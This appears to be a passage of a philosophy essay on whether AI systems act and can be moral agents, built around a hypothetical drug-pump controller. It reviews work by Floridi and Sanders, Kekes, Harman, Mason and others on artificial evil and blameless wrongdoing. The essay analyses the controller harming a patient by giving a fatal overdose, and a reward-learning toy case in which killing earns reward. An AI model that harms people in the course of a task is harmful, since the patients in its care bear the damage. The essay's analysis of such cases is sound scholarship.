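That is a fair answer to the sceptic, but Powers goes further and asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it. He says he can think of none, but one could say the same of a thermostat. His case is more convincing when it rests on the role of the vehicle's symbols in tracking the road and controlling the wheels.

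Powers also concludes more than he has shown. He calls something a moral agent if it acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Something can do that without understanding right and wrong. A toddler who bites his sister to get a toy back would qualify, yet Powers says it would be very strange to call small children moral agents. His argument is better read as showing that a computer could act, but it leaves open whether a computer could be a moral agent in the ordinary sense.

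### Whether present AI systems act

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy. Their reasons are that these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, can't authentically shape their engagement with the world, and can't reflect critically on their own values.

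The complaint about reflection can't show that the systems don't act. Formosa and colleagues call a bear that steals food from campers and a bacterium agents, though presumably neither reflects on its values. They bring in reflection and authenticity mainly to explain full autonomy, which is a much higher standard. They also compare present AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and had their values imposed on them, and such people certainly act, even if they lack autonomy.

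Their remaining objection is that a machine-learning system optimises a target that somebody else fixed in advance, whereas a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. They add that language models only react to prompts and can't learn from experience as it happens.

This fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than it fits newer systems. Suppose someone gives a language model access to a hospital's computers and asks it why the pump logs disagree with the pharmacy's records. The model works for five hours. It writes a plan, searches the logs and runs a script, which fails. After reading the error message, it changes the plan and checks whether two clocks are out of step. Chai and Railton describe the same pattern in a smaller task, where an agent told to buy a cinema ticket looks up showtimes and reviews without further instructions.

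Nobody programmed the model to reconcile these particular records. The user asked for that in the morning, and could have asked for almost anything else. The model also doesn't wait for a new instruction at each step, since what it finds determines what it does next. So the phrase "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" describes it poorly.

Part of the complaint still holds, because the final goal came from the user and the model has nothing at stake in whether the records match. Its internal settings usually stay fixed while it works, so it retains nothing from the task unless someone keeps its notes, although Chai and Railton mention newer methods that let a model adapt during use. People who think agency requires self-maintenance can still deny that the model is an agent, but mainly because it isn't enough like a living thing rather than because its objectives are rigid.

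The model has a better claim to be acting under the standard theory. Semler points out that if intending to do something means having a plan, intention has more to do with working out means to an end than with any feeling. The model wrote down a plan, but this matters only if the plan causes the later steps, because a model could produce a plausible plan and then not follow it. One could test this by deleting a step from the plan and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Even if it does, how close such systems can come to genuine logical reasoning is an open question, as Chai and Railton say.

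Luciano Floridi shares the sceptics' low opinion of what goes on inside these systems, but thinks they still act. He summed up this view in the title of a 2023 editorial on ChatGPT, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. Van Lier quotes him as saying that we have separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Floridi now calls this "Artificial Agency" and distinguishes it from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of mechanisms and the intentionality of human beings. The abstract of his Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

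On this view the model with the pump logs obviously acts, but whether it lacks intentions is less obvious. If an intention is whatever holds a plan together and guides the steps, the model may well have one, and Floridi shouldn't have conceded that it has none. If having an intention requires real understanding, he may be right that the model has none, but then the standard theory wouldn't count its behaviour as intentional action. He and the sceptics would then disagree about what to call the model's behaviour, even though they agree about how the model works.

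Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency isn't a property anyone can locate inside a system, and that people settle who or what has it in their dealings with each other. They warn that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, since blame could then shift from the company to the model. This is a good reason to be wary of the label in an advertisement, but a company's motive for using it is no evidence either way about whether the model's plan guided its work.

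### The pump controller

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a test that looks at how a system works inside. They think behaviour alone is a bad guide to agency, and object that some accounts, including Floridi's recent one, would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent.

Their test sorts systems into three classes, which we can illustrate with three pumps:

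- A Class I pump gives 2 mg for each point on a pain scale. A score of 5 produces 10 mg, and anyone who sees the dose can work out the score.
- A Class II pump doubles the average of the last three scores. Scores of 4, 5 and 6 produce 10 mg, but so do 5, 5 and 5. The pump has a memory, and its rule never changes.
- A Class III pump changes its own rule. If patients do badly after its doses, it starts to weigh their scores differently.

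Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can have genuine agency, and that some of these may lack it. By this test, a controller that stopped learning before the hospital installed it can't act, but one that kept learning at the bedside might.

Suppose two controllers have identical settings on the night of the overdose, but one has its learning switched off. They make the same calculation and choose the same 100 mg. The ability to learn played no part in either choice, so it is hard to see why only one dose could have been an action, as this account implies. Kagan and colleagues could reply that agency is a capacity that a system can have even when circumstances hide it, just as the best poker player can lose because of bad cards. But people who can act also make movements that are not actions, such as falling downstairs, so whether the dose was an action depends on what produced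 it.

On the standard theory, behaviour is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Suppose the controller of a drug pump stores an estimate of a patient's pain and a target for it, and picks the dose that it predicts will bring the two together. On a functional view, the estimate serves as a belief and the target as a desire, so setting the dose is a very simple action. It is still an action if the controller chooses 100 mg because it learned from old records in which somebody typed 100 for 10, just as a nurse who follows a misprinted chart still acts. But if the controller chooses 10 mg and a power surge then changes the figure, the change is not its action, any more than it would be a nurse's action if a tremor threw her arm against the pump.

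Someone who rejects the functional view, or thinks only living things have goals of their own, will say the controller did not act in either case.

### What depends on the answer

If the surge caused the overdose, the controller had no motive for giving 100 mg and performed no act that could be wrong. If the dose came from the controller's own estimate and target, there is at least an act and a motive to judge. It doesn't follow that the controller did wrong, since a bacterium that swims into a wound also acts by the minimal standard, and nobody accuses it of wrongdoing.

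We can judge a system's motive only if it has a reason as well as a goal, and a bacterium probably has no reasons. If the controller acts in Davidson's sense, it has a reason, because a primary reason makes its behaviour an action. That reason would be to relieve the man's pain, which would count as a good motive in a nurse.

The man's family don't need to answer these questions to mourn his death. Whatever the answers are, the hospital has reason to buy a pump that can't deliver more than 20 mg.

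## Evil without a responsible author, and moral agency without a mind

A landslide that crushes a herd of deer is a natural evil. War, torture and psychological cruelty are moral evils, because responsible agents cause them. Philosophers have used this distinction mainly to discuss how a good and all-powerful God could allow either kind of evil. Believers can attribute moral evil to human freedom, but floods, famines and diseases are harder to explain.

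The pump controller's overdose doesn't fit comfortably under either natural or moral evil. Software isn't part of nature in the way a flood is, and on most views it can't bear responsibility. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, proposed a third category, artificial evil, for the harm that artificial agents do. That proposal is easier to accept than their later claim that some artificial agents are also moral agents, in a sense that requires neither a mind nor responsibility.

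### Evil as damage

Floridi and Sanders apply the word "evil" primarily to actions. Intentions are evil if they lead, or could lead, to evil actions, and a person is evil if most of their intentions or actions are. But nobody can list all of a person's intentions, past and future, so it is hard to say whether anyone is evil by this definition. They take this difficulty as further support for the view that agents are evil only derivatively.

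They define an action as evil if it damages, or could damage, the welfare of its patient severely and unnecessarily, where the patient is whoever or whatever the action affects. They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent wanted or understood, so the toddler's overdose can meet it just as the murderous nurse's can.

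The word "unnecessarily" matters because severe damage can be necessary, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous foot. Judging whether the damage is necessary requires a view about what is worth losing to save a life.

The definition comes with a model from object-oriented programming, in which self-contained objects send each other messages and the make-up of the receiving object determines what a message does to it. Similarly, a 100 mg dose of the drug kills the man on the pump but might not kill someone who has taken it for years. Evil is therefore a relation between an agent, an action and a patient's welfare, not something that passes from the pump into the man along with the drug. Floridi and Sanders answer the worry that this makes pain and suffering sound unreal by replying that quantum physics doesn't seem to do justice to chairs and tables either.

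They also use "action" very broadly, to mean any process that starts in one thing and changes another. A flood acts in this sense, though not on the standard theory of action. An evil action is then little more than a bad outcome with a source, so it is easy to agree that toddlers and software can perform evil actions without conceding that they can do wrong.

Their moral patients include files and programs as well as people and animals. They accept that someone has to make a value judgement, because deleting data might destroy something useful or might only clear out what nobody can reach any more. Once people have ranked the possible states of a computer system from better to worse, whether a program ever moves the system to a worse state is a matter of proof. If it does so from even one starting point, they count its action as evil. Few people will think of a deleted file as a victim,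 but the pump case doesn't depend on this, since the man is a moral patient on any view.

### Four kinds of agent

Floridi and Sanders sort agents by whether people made them and by whether they govern themselves. A self-governing agent senses its surroundings, has some control over its actions, and pursues its own goals without anyone else intervening.

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Self-governing | A person, an animal | A robot, an expert system, a computer virus |
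| Not self-governing | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Evil is moral when responsible agents in the top left box cause it. It is natural when anything else in the left column causes it, including people and animals that aren't responsible, and artificial when anything in the right column does. Their examples include an innocent person who dies because traffic held up the ambulance, and a monitor that restarts in the middle of surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs. They think that when we call such cases bad luck or technical incidents, we are only admitting that we don't understand them.

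Under this classification, an overdose caused by the controller is an artificial evil, one caused by the murderous nurse is a moral evil, and one caused by the toddler or the tremor is a natural evil. It sounds odd to call the toddler's act a natural evil, but this follows from the rule that moral evil requires responsibility.

Earlier in the same paper, Floridi and Sanders define natural evil differently, as whatever people do not start and cannot prevent, defuse or control. By that definition, fewer evils count as natural as technology improves. A future death from smallpox would be a moral evil, and most of the ten plagues of Egypt would be moral evils today because of human negligence. The two definitions conflict if a lock on the pump would have kept the toddler out. His overdose was then preventable, so it wasn't a natural evil by the earlier definition, but it still counts as one in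 the table.

One definition is about who could have stopped the harm, and the other is about what produced it. It would have been better to keep them separate, because a death caused by a machine or a flood can also be somebody's fault.

### Kekes and evil actions that reflect on nobody

The idea of artificial evil assumes that an action can be evil even if its agent isn't responsible for it. The philosopher John Kekes disagrees. According to Floridi and Sanders, he defines an evil action as one that causes serious and morally unjustified harm, and he holds that every such action reflects badly on its agent, who is responsible for it.

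Kekes counts an action as autonomous only if the agent chooses it without being forced, understands its significance, and has judged it better than the available alternatives. Many cruel people don't meet these conditions. A man who grew up among bullies may humiliate his children every evening without ever having compared this with other ways of treating them. Kekes still wants to hold such people responsible, so he denies that they can excuse themselves by appealing to the principle that "ought implies can", which says that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it.

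Floridi and Sanders would rather keep the principle and give up the claim that every evil action reflects on its agent. They say Kekes has defined freedom, whereas autonomy usually means only that something regulates itself. A dog or a program can be autonomous in this weaker sense and cause serious, unjustified harm without being responsible. People can also cause such harm without being responsible, as Oedipus did when he killed his father and married his mother after doing his best to avoid both. His story is a tragedy because he did something terrible without being to blame.

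Because Kekes makes a claim about all evil actions, a single counterexample would refute it. The controller's overdose looks like one, but Kekes could deny that it is an evil action. He might say that harm is "morally unjustified" only if it comes from someone who could have been asked to justify it, which the controller could not. Floridi and Sanders could answer that harm is unjustified whenever there is no good reason for it to happen. Both are natural ways to understand the word, so the case against Kekes is weaker than it looks. Oedipus is a better counterexample than the controller because he could give reasons for what he did.

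The bully's case is harder for both sides. If he couldn't have acted otherwise, the principle that "ought implies can" seems to clear him of blame, and many people will think that too lenient.

Even for Floridi and Sanders, evil actions can reflect on their agents in one sense. They allow us to call an animal or a program evil, in a derivative sense, if it regularly produces evil actions. A controller that killed someone every week would qualify, though they add that this wouldn't justify abusing it. But calling the controller evil in this sense is much like calling a stretch of road dangerous. It doesn't reflect on the controller's character in the way Kekes had in mind.

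### Human evil by other means

Another objection is that people made the controller, so they are responsible for the harm it does. Artificial evil would then be ordinary moral evil that people commit with a new tool. Theologians have a similar problem, because someone who believes God created the world can blame God for floods.

Floridi and Sanders mention the reply that people still talk of "natural" evil rather than "divine" evil, but admit that it is weak. A label that names the nearest cause doesn't settle who is to blame. Their better reply is to distinguish two kinds of artificial agent. Pollution depends directly on what people do, so Floridi and Sanders accept that the evil it causes is moral. A self-governing program is more like a child. Parents may be partly to blame for what their child does, but the child's sins don't normally pass to them.

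They support the comparison by pointing to programs that make random choices and programs that learn. Someone who gives away a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions others make by tossing it. Similarly, they say the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were only indirectly responsible for its win. It had learned from many games, and its programmers couldn't explain its play in chess terms.

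The coin is a poor comparison for anything in a hospital. If an engineer built a pump that tossed a coin to choose between 10 mg and 100 mg, the unpredictability of the toss would be the main reason to blame her. Likewise, an engineer who can't foresee what dose a learning controller will choose has more reason to limit the doses it can choose.

The comparison with children has a similar weakness. Grown-up children answer for their own crimes, so their parents don't have to. A toddler can't answer for himself, so when one kills a patient, people ask who was supposed to be watching him. The controller can't answer for itself either, so the same question arises. Floridi and Sanders also compare artificial agents to pets, which seems closer, but people often hold owners responsible for what their dogs do.

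Still, the parents' fault is different from the child's action. If they let the toddler wander round the ward, they were careless, but they didn't press the button. Similarly, an engineer who never tested the controller on high pain scores did something wrong months before it gave the man 100 mg and he died. One can call the engineer's carelessness a moral evil and the overdose an artificial one. So artificial evil is a usable category even if someone is always to blame, though dividing the blame among many people is a separate problem.

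### What an observer can see

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, by the same two authors, moves from evil without responsibility to moral agency without responsibility. It starts from the idea that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are features that someone chooses to record, each with a range of possible values. A nurse might record the man's pain score and the dose. An engineer might also record every number in the controller's memory, while an accountant might record only the price of the pump and the cost of repairs.

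The answers are still not arbitrary, because some levels are better than others for a given purpose, and people who use the same level can check each other's answers.

At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings. People and earthquakes both do that, so Floridi and Sanders use a more detailed level that requires interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The controller is interactive because it receives a pain score and delivers a dose. It is autonomous if it can revise its forecast of the man's pain without new input. It is adaptable if its rules change with experience, such as by dosing more cautiously after several patients do badly.

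Their best illustration is Menace, a machine that the AI researcher Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and an operator selects Menace's move by drawing a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made. If it ties or wins, the operator adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games it never loses.

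An observer can see Menace adapt over a whole tournament but not in a single game. At the tournament level it meets all three conditions, so it is an agent. But someone who opens the boxes will find that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random and then adjusting the number of beads. At this most detailed level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

By the same reasoning, a learning controller is an agent to the nurse but perhaps not to the engineer. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, think the designer can see something important that the user can't. They describe artificial agents as running on tables of instructions. If a program can't modify its table, they say, the designer can see that it differs from a human being. It is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Even if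 the program can rewrite the whole table, and so has a kind of learning and intentionality, they argue that the designer still has strong moral responsibility.

A defender of levels could reply that the designer's view isn't special. A scientist with enough information about a nurse's brain might find that the nurse follows fixed rules too, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the nurse had never done anything.

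This reply protects the controller's agency, but it makes the observer's role harder to accept. If Menace stops being an agent when someone opens the boxes, its agency depends partly on how little the observer knows. A manufacturer could then make its pump an agent from its users' point of view by keeping the code secret, and reverse this by publishing the code. Nobody thinks a nurse is an agent only because her colleagues can't read her neurons. It would be more natural to say that Menace learns, and that the person who opens the boxes finds out how.

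### Accountability without responsibility

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines a moral agent as an agent capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. The paper describes two agents on a hospital ward, both of which monitor patients, adjust treatments and learn from their mistakes. One kills a patient and the other cures a patient. One is a human being and the other is a program, but someone who observes only these three behaviours and the results can't tell which is which. The paper concludes that anyone who calls one a moral agent should say the same of the other.

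By itself, this shows only that these observables don't separate people from programs. An observer who recorded only height and weight might be unable to tell a nurse from a statue. The argument therefore depends on whether they have left out any observable that matters, and they discuss four candidates.

They say that adding goals would make no difference, since programs can pursue goals too. They leave out mental states because nobody can observe these directly, even in other people. They think a program is free enough if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently. On the fourth candidate, responsibility, they agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but they deny that a moral agent has to be open to either.

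To explain this, they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. It is also responsible only if it had the right intentional states. Oedipus was accountable for his father's death but not responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried skier is a source of good, although the dog is playing a game. Parents tell a toddler that biting is bad long before they think he deserves blame.

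These examples show that we can judge what an agent did without blaming it, but they don't show that being a source of good or evil is a kind of agency worth calling moral. Floridi and Sanders compare fixing a harmful program to raising the banks of a river, neither of which is a punishment. But the river is also a source of harm, and they don't think it is a moral agent. So the program counts as one because it can learn and act without prompting, and they need to explain why those abilities give it a moral role that the river lacks.

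They have a practical reason for treating the program differently. They suggest that people could censure artificial agents in stages, first by monitoring and modifying them, then by disconnecting them, and finally by deleting them without a backup. Antivirus programs already offer similar options for infected files. This is sensible advice, but a hospital would take most of these steps with a faulty pump even if nobody considered the pump accountable.

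### Fifteen milligrams

The last part of Floridi and Sanders's account distinguishes good agents from evil ones. They treat morality as a threshold on the observables. Someone picks a quantity that depends on what they can observe and sets a limit for it. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the limit, and evil if any action exceeds it.

Suppose the quantity is a dose and the limit is 15 mg. The controller gives 8 mg, 10 mg, 12 mg and then 100 mg. It is a good agent after the first three doses and an evil one after the fourth. Observers can judge this without asking what the controller wanted or whether it understood anything, and two people with the same records will reach the same verdict.

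But the verdict depends heavily on the choice of rule.

| Rule | Verdict after 8, 10 and 12 mg | Verdict after the 100 mg dose |
|---|---|---|
| No dose above 15 mg | Good | Evil |
| No dose above 11 mg | Evil | Evil |
| No dose above 200 mg | Good | Good |
| No dose more than 5 mg away from the 10 mg prescribed | Good | Evil |

A pump that gave the man nothing all night would also be good by the 15 mg rule, although he would be in agony. The rule about staying close to the prescription avoids this problem, since 0 mg is 10 mg away from what the doctor ordered. But by that rule, a pump that followed a bad prescription exactly would also be good.

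For an email filter, Floridi and Sanders suggest limiting the percentage of messages that it handles wrongly. A similar rule for the pump might say that no more than 1% of doses may exceed 15 mg. The controller gave only four doses, so one overdose is 25% of them, and the controller is evil under this rule. If it had given 99 safe doses first, the overdose would be exactly 1% of the total, and the controller would be morally good on the night it killed the patient. People can tolerate a few lost emails, but deaths are different, and a 1% limit doesn't account for that.

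Nothing in the controller determines which rule to use. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people must use their ethical judgement to set the limit. Whether this makes the account circular depends on whether the threshold is meant to explain that judgement or only to apply it. The hospital presumably chose 15 mg because larger doses can kill, and death is bad. The badness of death explains the number, so the number can't explain why death is bad. Similarly, a speed limit lets the police identify exactly who broke it, but it doesn't explain why hitting a pedestrian is wrong.

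The threshold is therefore a useful, non-circular way to check behaviour against a judgement that people have already made. But it leaves out the essential part of an account of what makes an agent good or evil, because any limit, including 200 mg, will produce a verdict.

In one of their examples, a commercial game uses something like Menace as the player's opponent, and they say the software behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable period of learning. The player would win too easily, and the game might not sell. Most people would call such a game disappointing, or at worst falsely advertised if the box promised a challenge.

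Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to earn numerical rewards, raises the same difficulty. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) discuss a toy problem called Cake or Death, which other researchers had used to show how a program might learn to act ethically. The program doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one possible situation, baking earns a reward of 1, and in the other, killing three people earns 3. The best strategy is to ask which situation it is in and then do whatever earns the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the rewards set the moral standard, killing three people is the morally best act in the second situation. The program has calculated correctly, but whoever chose the rewards treated killing as something that might be ethical.

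### Whether it covers too much

The three conditions exclude some things that nobody wants to call moral agents, such as an earthquake or an ordinary thermostat, which only responds to the temperature. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt the 2004 paper's definition of a moral agent but combine it with the most abstract definition of an agent, a system that is part of an environment and produces an effect on it. Taken literally, this would make an earthquake a moral agent, which shows how much the definition depends on the three conditions. The problem makes little difference to Knoks and Slavkovik because their subject is learning programs.

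Even with the conditions, the definition covers a lot. An email filter that learns from its user's corrections is a moral agent if the emails matter to anyone. A person's immune system is presumably one too, since it responds to infections, changes state by itself, learns from past exposure, and can either save the person's life or attack their joints. But it would be strange to call an immune system that causes arthritis an evil moral agent.

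Requiring that an agent be able to cause good or evil rules out few things, because almost anything that acts near people can do that. The matchbox machine can't hurt anyone while it sits on a shelf, but it could if someone connected it to the controls of a drug pump.

The definition also excludes a controller with its learning switched off, as does the test that Kagan and colleagues propose. The older category of artificial evil handles this case better because it also covers the overdose that controller delivers.

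Floridi and Sanders call extending the class of moral agents the "cost" of their approach. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) thinks this goes too far, because it lowers the threshold for moral agency and so gives up the common intuition that humanity and morality have a special relation. This intuition isn't an argument, and he doesn't explain what the relation is. He also doubts that talk of systems escapes the human point of view, as Floridi and Sanders hope it will, because people decide where one system ends and the next begins.

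The pump shows what he means. The software gave the overdose, but so did the pump that contains it, and so in a sense did the hospital. Floridi and Sanders allow organisations to be moral agents too, so the source of the man's death could be any of the three, depending on which one someone treats as the agent. They might accept this, since they want people to choose a level of abstraction and state their choice. But they would then need to give up the idea that their method identifies *the* source of an evil.

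Coeckelbergh would rather judge responsibility by appearances. In daily life, he says, we never see into other people's minds, and we hold them responsible because of how they seem. If a robot seemed to choose freely and understand morality, we could hold it "virtually" responsible, though he thought no robot of his day gave that impression. This may describe how people will treat robots, but it is an unreliable way to judge what a robot did. If a manufacturer gave one of two identical controllers a worried face and an apologetic voice, that controller might seem more responsible for its overdose, though both had calculated the dose in the same way.

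### Whether it only redefines "moral agent"

In its ordinary sense, "moral agent" includes being answerable. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats it as a fairly uncontroversial point about the concept that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them, where "accountable" means "morally responsible". By this usage, a moral agent that can't be responsible for anything is a contradiction in terms.

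*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* replies that the ordinary concept of moral agency conflates finding the source of some good or evil with deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame. It argues that its critics wrongly assume all moral evaluation comes down to responsibility. The rescue dog shows that this assumption is wrong, but critics can accept this and still reject the new definition. The phrase "source of good or evil" is clear, and it doesn't suggest that the dog has duties.

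Knoks and Slavkovik take what seems the most reasonable position. They adopt the definition but note that some readers will think it covers too many animals and too many agents that nobody can hold responsible. They say it is best to treat it as stipulative, meaning a decision about how to use a term. Their reason for using it is practical. Even very simple agents can harm or help people, so it is in our interest to design them to do less harm and more good.

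Knoks and Slavkovik require very little of a program to call it a moral agent, but they require more to call its behaviour moral. They want researchers who call a program's behaviour "moral" to be able to say whether they mean that it is right, good, fitting, or supported by moral reasons. In one of their examples, a program playing a version of the video game Pac-Man learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts. They deny that there is any principled basis for calling its behaviour moral, because its rewards mixed points in the game with penalties that were supposed to be ethical.

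Floridi and Sanders stipulate what their terms mean, so their definitions can't be false, but they can be unhelpful. They consider it an advantage that, with these terms, people will be less inclined to keep searching for a responsible human whenever something evil happens. That is an advantage only when no human is responsible. If the engineer skipped the tests, a hospital inquiry that ended by holding the controller accountable would have missed the engineer's responsibility.

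We also learn nothing new about the controller from the stipulation. Under the 15 mg rule, calling the controller an evil moral agent means that it can learn and act without a prompt, and that it gave at least one dose above 15 mg. The hospital could find all of that in the manual and the pump's records.

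## Whether an act can be wrong when its agent cannot be blamed

The pump's records show that the controller gave 100 mg, but not whether giving it was wrong. People sometimes do wrong without being to blame for it, so the act could have been wrong even though it makes no sense to blame a pump, which many people will take as a reason to think it wasn't.

### Excuses and exemptions

Elizabeth Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) describes Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. If the mistake isn't her fault, she seems blameless. Most people would still say that poisoning Bill was wrong, and anyone who knew it was cyanide would have told her to stop.

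Not all ignorance excuses. Harman compares Anne with Alice, who thinks there is an even chance that her spoon contains cyanide and tips the contents into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know it is cyanide either, but she is clearly to blame. Harman concludes that if anything excuses Anne, it is her false belief and not her mere lack of knowledge.

This makes the careless nurse harder to excuse. She falsely believed that she had typed 10, much as Anne believed that she had sugar. But she didn't believe that it was all right to skip checking the display. Harman describes a similar case, in which a doctor forgets to check a chart and prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who is allergic to it. The doctor knows that she should check charts. Harman claims only that the usual argument from ignorance doesn't show that this doctor is blameless, not that she is to blame.

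Anne has an excuse, which clears a responsible agent of blame for one act. If she had known about the cyanide, she would have been to blame. The toddler has an exemption, which means he can't be blamed for anything he does. He wouldn't have been to blame even if someone had told him that the button was dangerous. So even if Anne did wrong blamelessly, it doesn't follow that the toddler did.

Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that because an agent can do wrong in a single case without being responsible, it is plausible that some agents can do wrong but can never be responsible for it. In her example, someone coerces Kanav into stealing his coworker's dog. The theft is wrong, but Kanav isn't responsible for it. An opponent could reply that Kanav can do wrong only because he is generally capable of being responsible. Semler finds this implausible because it makes the capacity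 to do wrong depend on a more sophisticated capacity, responsibility, even when the agent isn't using it.

An ability can affect whether someone has broken a rule even when she isn't using it. A tired chess player who moves her bishop like a knight has made an illegal move, although she isn't using her knowledge of the rules at that moment. A toddler who pushes the bishop to the same square hasn't, because he isn't playing chess. Perhaps doing wrong is similar, in which case we can't conclude anything about the toddler from the cases of Kanav and Anne.

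Some philosophers deny that even Anne did wrong. *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (Spelman 2017) defends subjectivism, the view that people's moral obligations depend on their beliefs. Its rivals are prospectivism, which holds that obligations depend on the evidence people have, and objectivism, which holds that they depend on neither beliefs nor evidence. Spelman imagines a doctor who believes, on good evidence, that a drug will probably cure her patient and certainly won't harm him. The drug kills him. Spelman says we might admit that she failed to do what was best, but we wouldn't say that she violated a moral obligation. If he is right, and if a wrong act is one that violates an obligation, then there is no blameless wrongdoing, and the toddler's act cannot be an example of it.

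Spelman accepts that, on his view, agents with no beliefs about what is morally best have no obligations, so the toddler had none. He also accepts that Hitler did nothing impermissible in ordering genocide if he believed it was for the best. Many readers will think this is enough to refute subjectivism. Spelman tries to soften this implication by keeping a separate notion of what is in fact morally best. In that sense, it would have been morally better for the doctor to do nothing, and presumably for the toddler to leave the button alone, whether or not he had any obligation to.

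### Wrongness defined through blame

If wrongness is partly a matter of blame, a being that nobody could ever blame may be unable to do wrong. John Stuart Mill thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person who did it ought to suffer for it, if only from their own conscience. *Morality and Blame* (Mason 2023) defends a view in this tradition, on which an act is morally wrong if and only if it violates standards that the agent would be morally blameworthy for violating without a moral excuse. A blameworthy person is a fitting target of guilt, resentment or indignation.

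The words "without a moral excuse" let the formula cover Anne's case. She violated a standard against poisoning people but had an excuse, so we have to ask whether she would have been blameworthy without it. She would have been, so her act was wrong even though she isn't blameworthy for it.

What the formula implies about the toddler depends on whether being two years old is a moral excuse:

- If only things like Anne's false belief count as excuses, being two isn't one. Even if the toddler violated the standard with no excuse of that sort, he wouldn't be blameworthy. So he did nothing wrong.
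- If exemptions count as excuses too, we have to imagine the toddler without his. He would then be someone who understood what an overdose was and could control himself. That person would be blameworthy, so the toddler did wrong.

On the wider reading, the formula counts too many acts as wrong. A lion without its exemption would be a creature that understood morality and killed gazelles anyway. If we would blame such a creature, the formula implies that real lions do wrong whenever they hunt. It is also hard to see why the guilt of an imaginary adult should show anything about a real child. The narrower reading is better, and on that reading neither the toddler nor the controller can do wrong.

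But the formula isn't independent evidence for this conclusion. Mason applies it only to objects of "deontic moral assessment", meaning things that can be right, wrong, required or permitted. Anyone who thinks a toddler's acts can't be assessed this way will exclude them before applying the formula, while anyone who thinks they can will say that the formula gives the wrong answer about them.

Mason also offers the formula partly as a proposal about how to use the word "wrong". He draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that many words have no single precise meaning. Some ways of making "mountain" precise, for instance, exclude anything less than a kilometre high. An analysis of "wrong" should fall near the middle of what people mean by it, and Mason thinks we can choose within that range by asking which concept is most useful to us. A hospital writing a disciplinary code has good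 reason to choose a concept tied to blame, while a parent who wants a word for what the toddler did, without blaming him, might choose differently.

### What a toddler can comply with

Another argument uses the principle that "ought implies can", which Floridi and Sanders defended against Kekes. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and a toddler can't do what morality demands, he has no duty to break. However, the toddler could have left the button alone in the ordinary sense of "could". A biscuit would have kept his hands busy. So the argument needs something stronger:

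1. If it was wrong for the toddler to press the button, he ought not to have pressed it.
2. Someone ought to do a thing only if they are able to do it because they see that they ought to.
3. The toddler wasn't able to see that he ought to leave the button alone.
4. So it wasn't wrong for him to press it.

The second premise requires that people be able to act from a sense of duty, not that they always do so. A nurse who checks the display only because she is afraid of losing her job has still done what she ought to do, provided she could have checked it from a sense of duty.

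*Responsibility First*, an article in the journal *Dialectica*, gives some support to this. It starts from an example of Wittgenstein's. If someone tells a man that he plays tennis badly, he can settle the matter by replying that he doesn't want to play any better. The same reply won't do if he is told that he has behaved like a beast, because he ought to want to behave better. According to the article, a moral obligation is one that a person should try with all their strength not to violate (unless another obligation overrides it), and should feel remorse for violating. It would be absurd to ask this of something that can't act. The article then proposes that being morally responsible is the same as meeting all the conditions for having moral obligations, so a being that could never be responsible would never have a moral obligation.

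The article acknowledges that a consequentialist can reject this. If morality requires us to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, an agent might be under that requirement even if it is not responsible for anything. The article also offers no proof of its view of obligation. It argues only that people who rationally hold the view can keep believing in moral responsibility without direct evidence for it.

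Semler leaves toddlers out for a different reason. She says it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards if they lack the moral concepts to understand what those standards demand. That is a good reason not to scold the toddler but a weaker reason to deny that he did wrong, because people can judge an act without holding anyone to a standard, as historians do when they judge the acts of the dead.

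A better defence of the second premise appeals to the purpose of "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that verdicts such as "good" and "better" bear directly only on what we should want, whereas verdicts such as "right" and "obligatory" also bear directly on what we should do. The toddler can't follow "Don't press that, it's wrong" as a moral instruction. It can guide the nurse beside him to grab his hand, but that concerns what she ought to do. If a verdict of wrongness must be one that the agent could in principle have used, it can't apply to the toddler's act. A consequentialist may reply that this puts too much weight on how we use the word, and that the verdict can be true even if the toddler can't use it.

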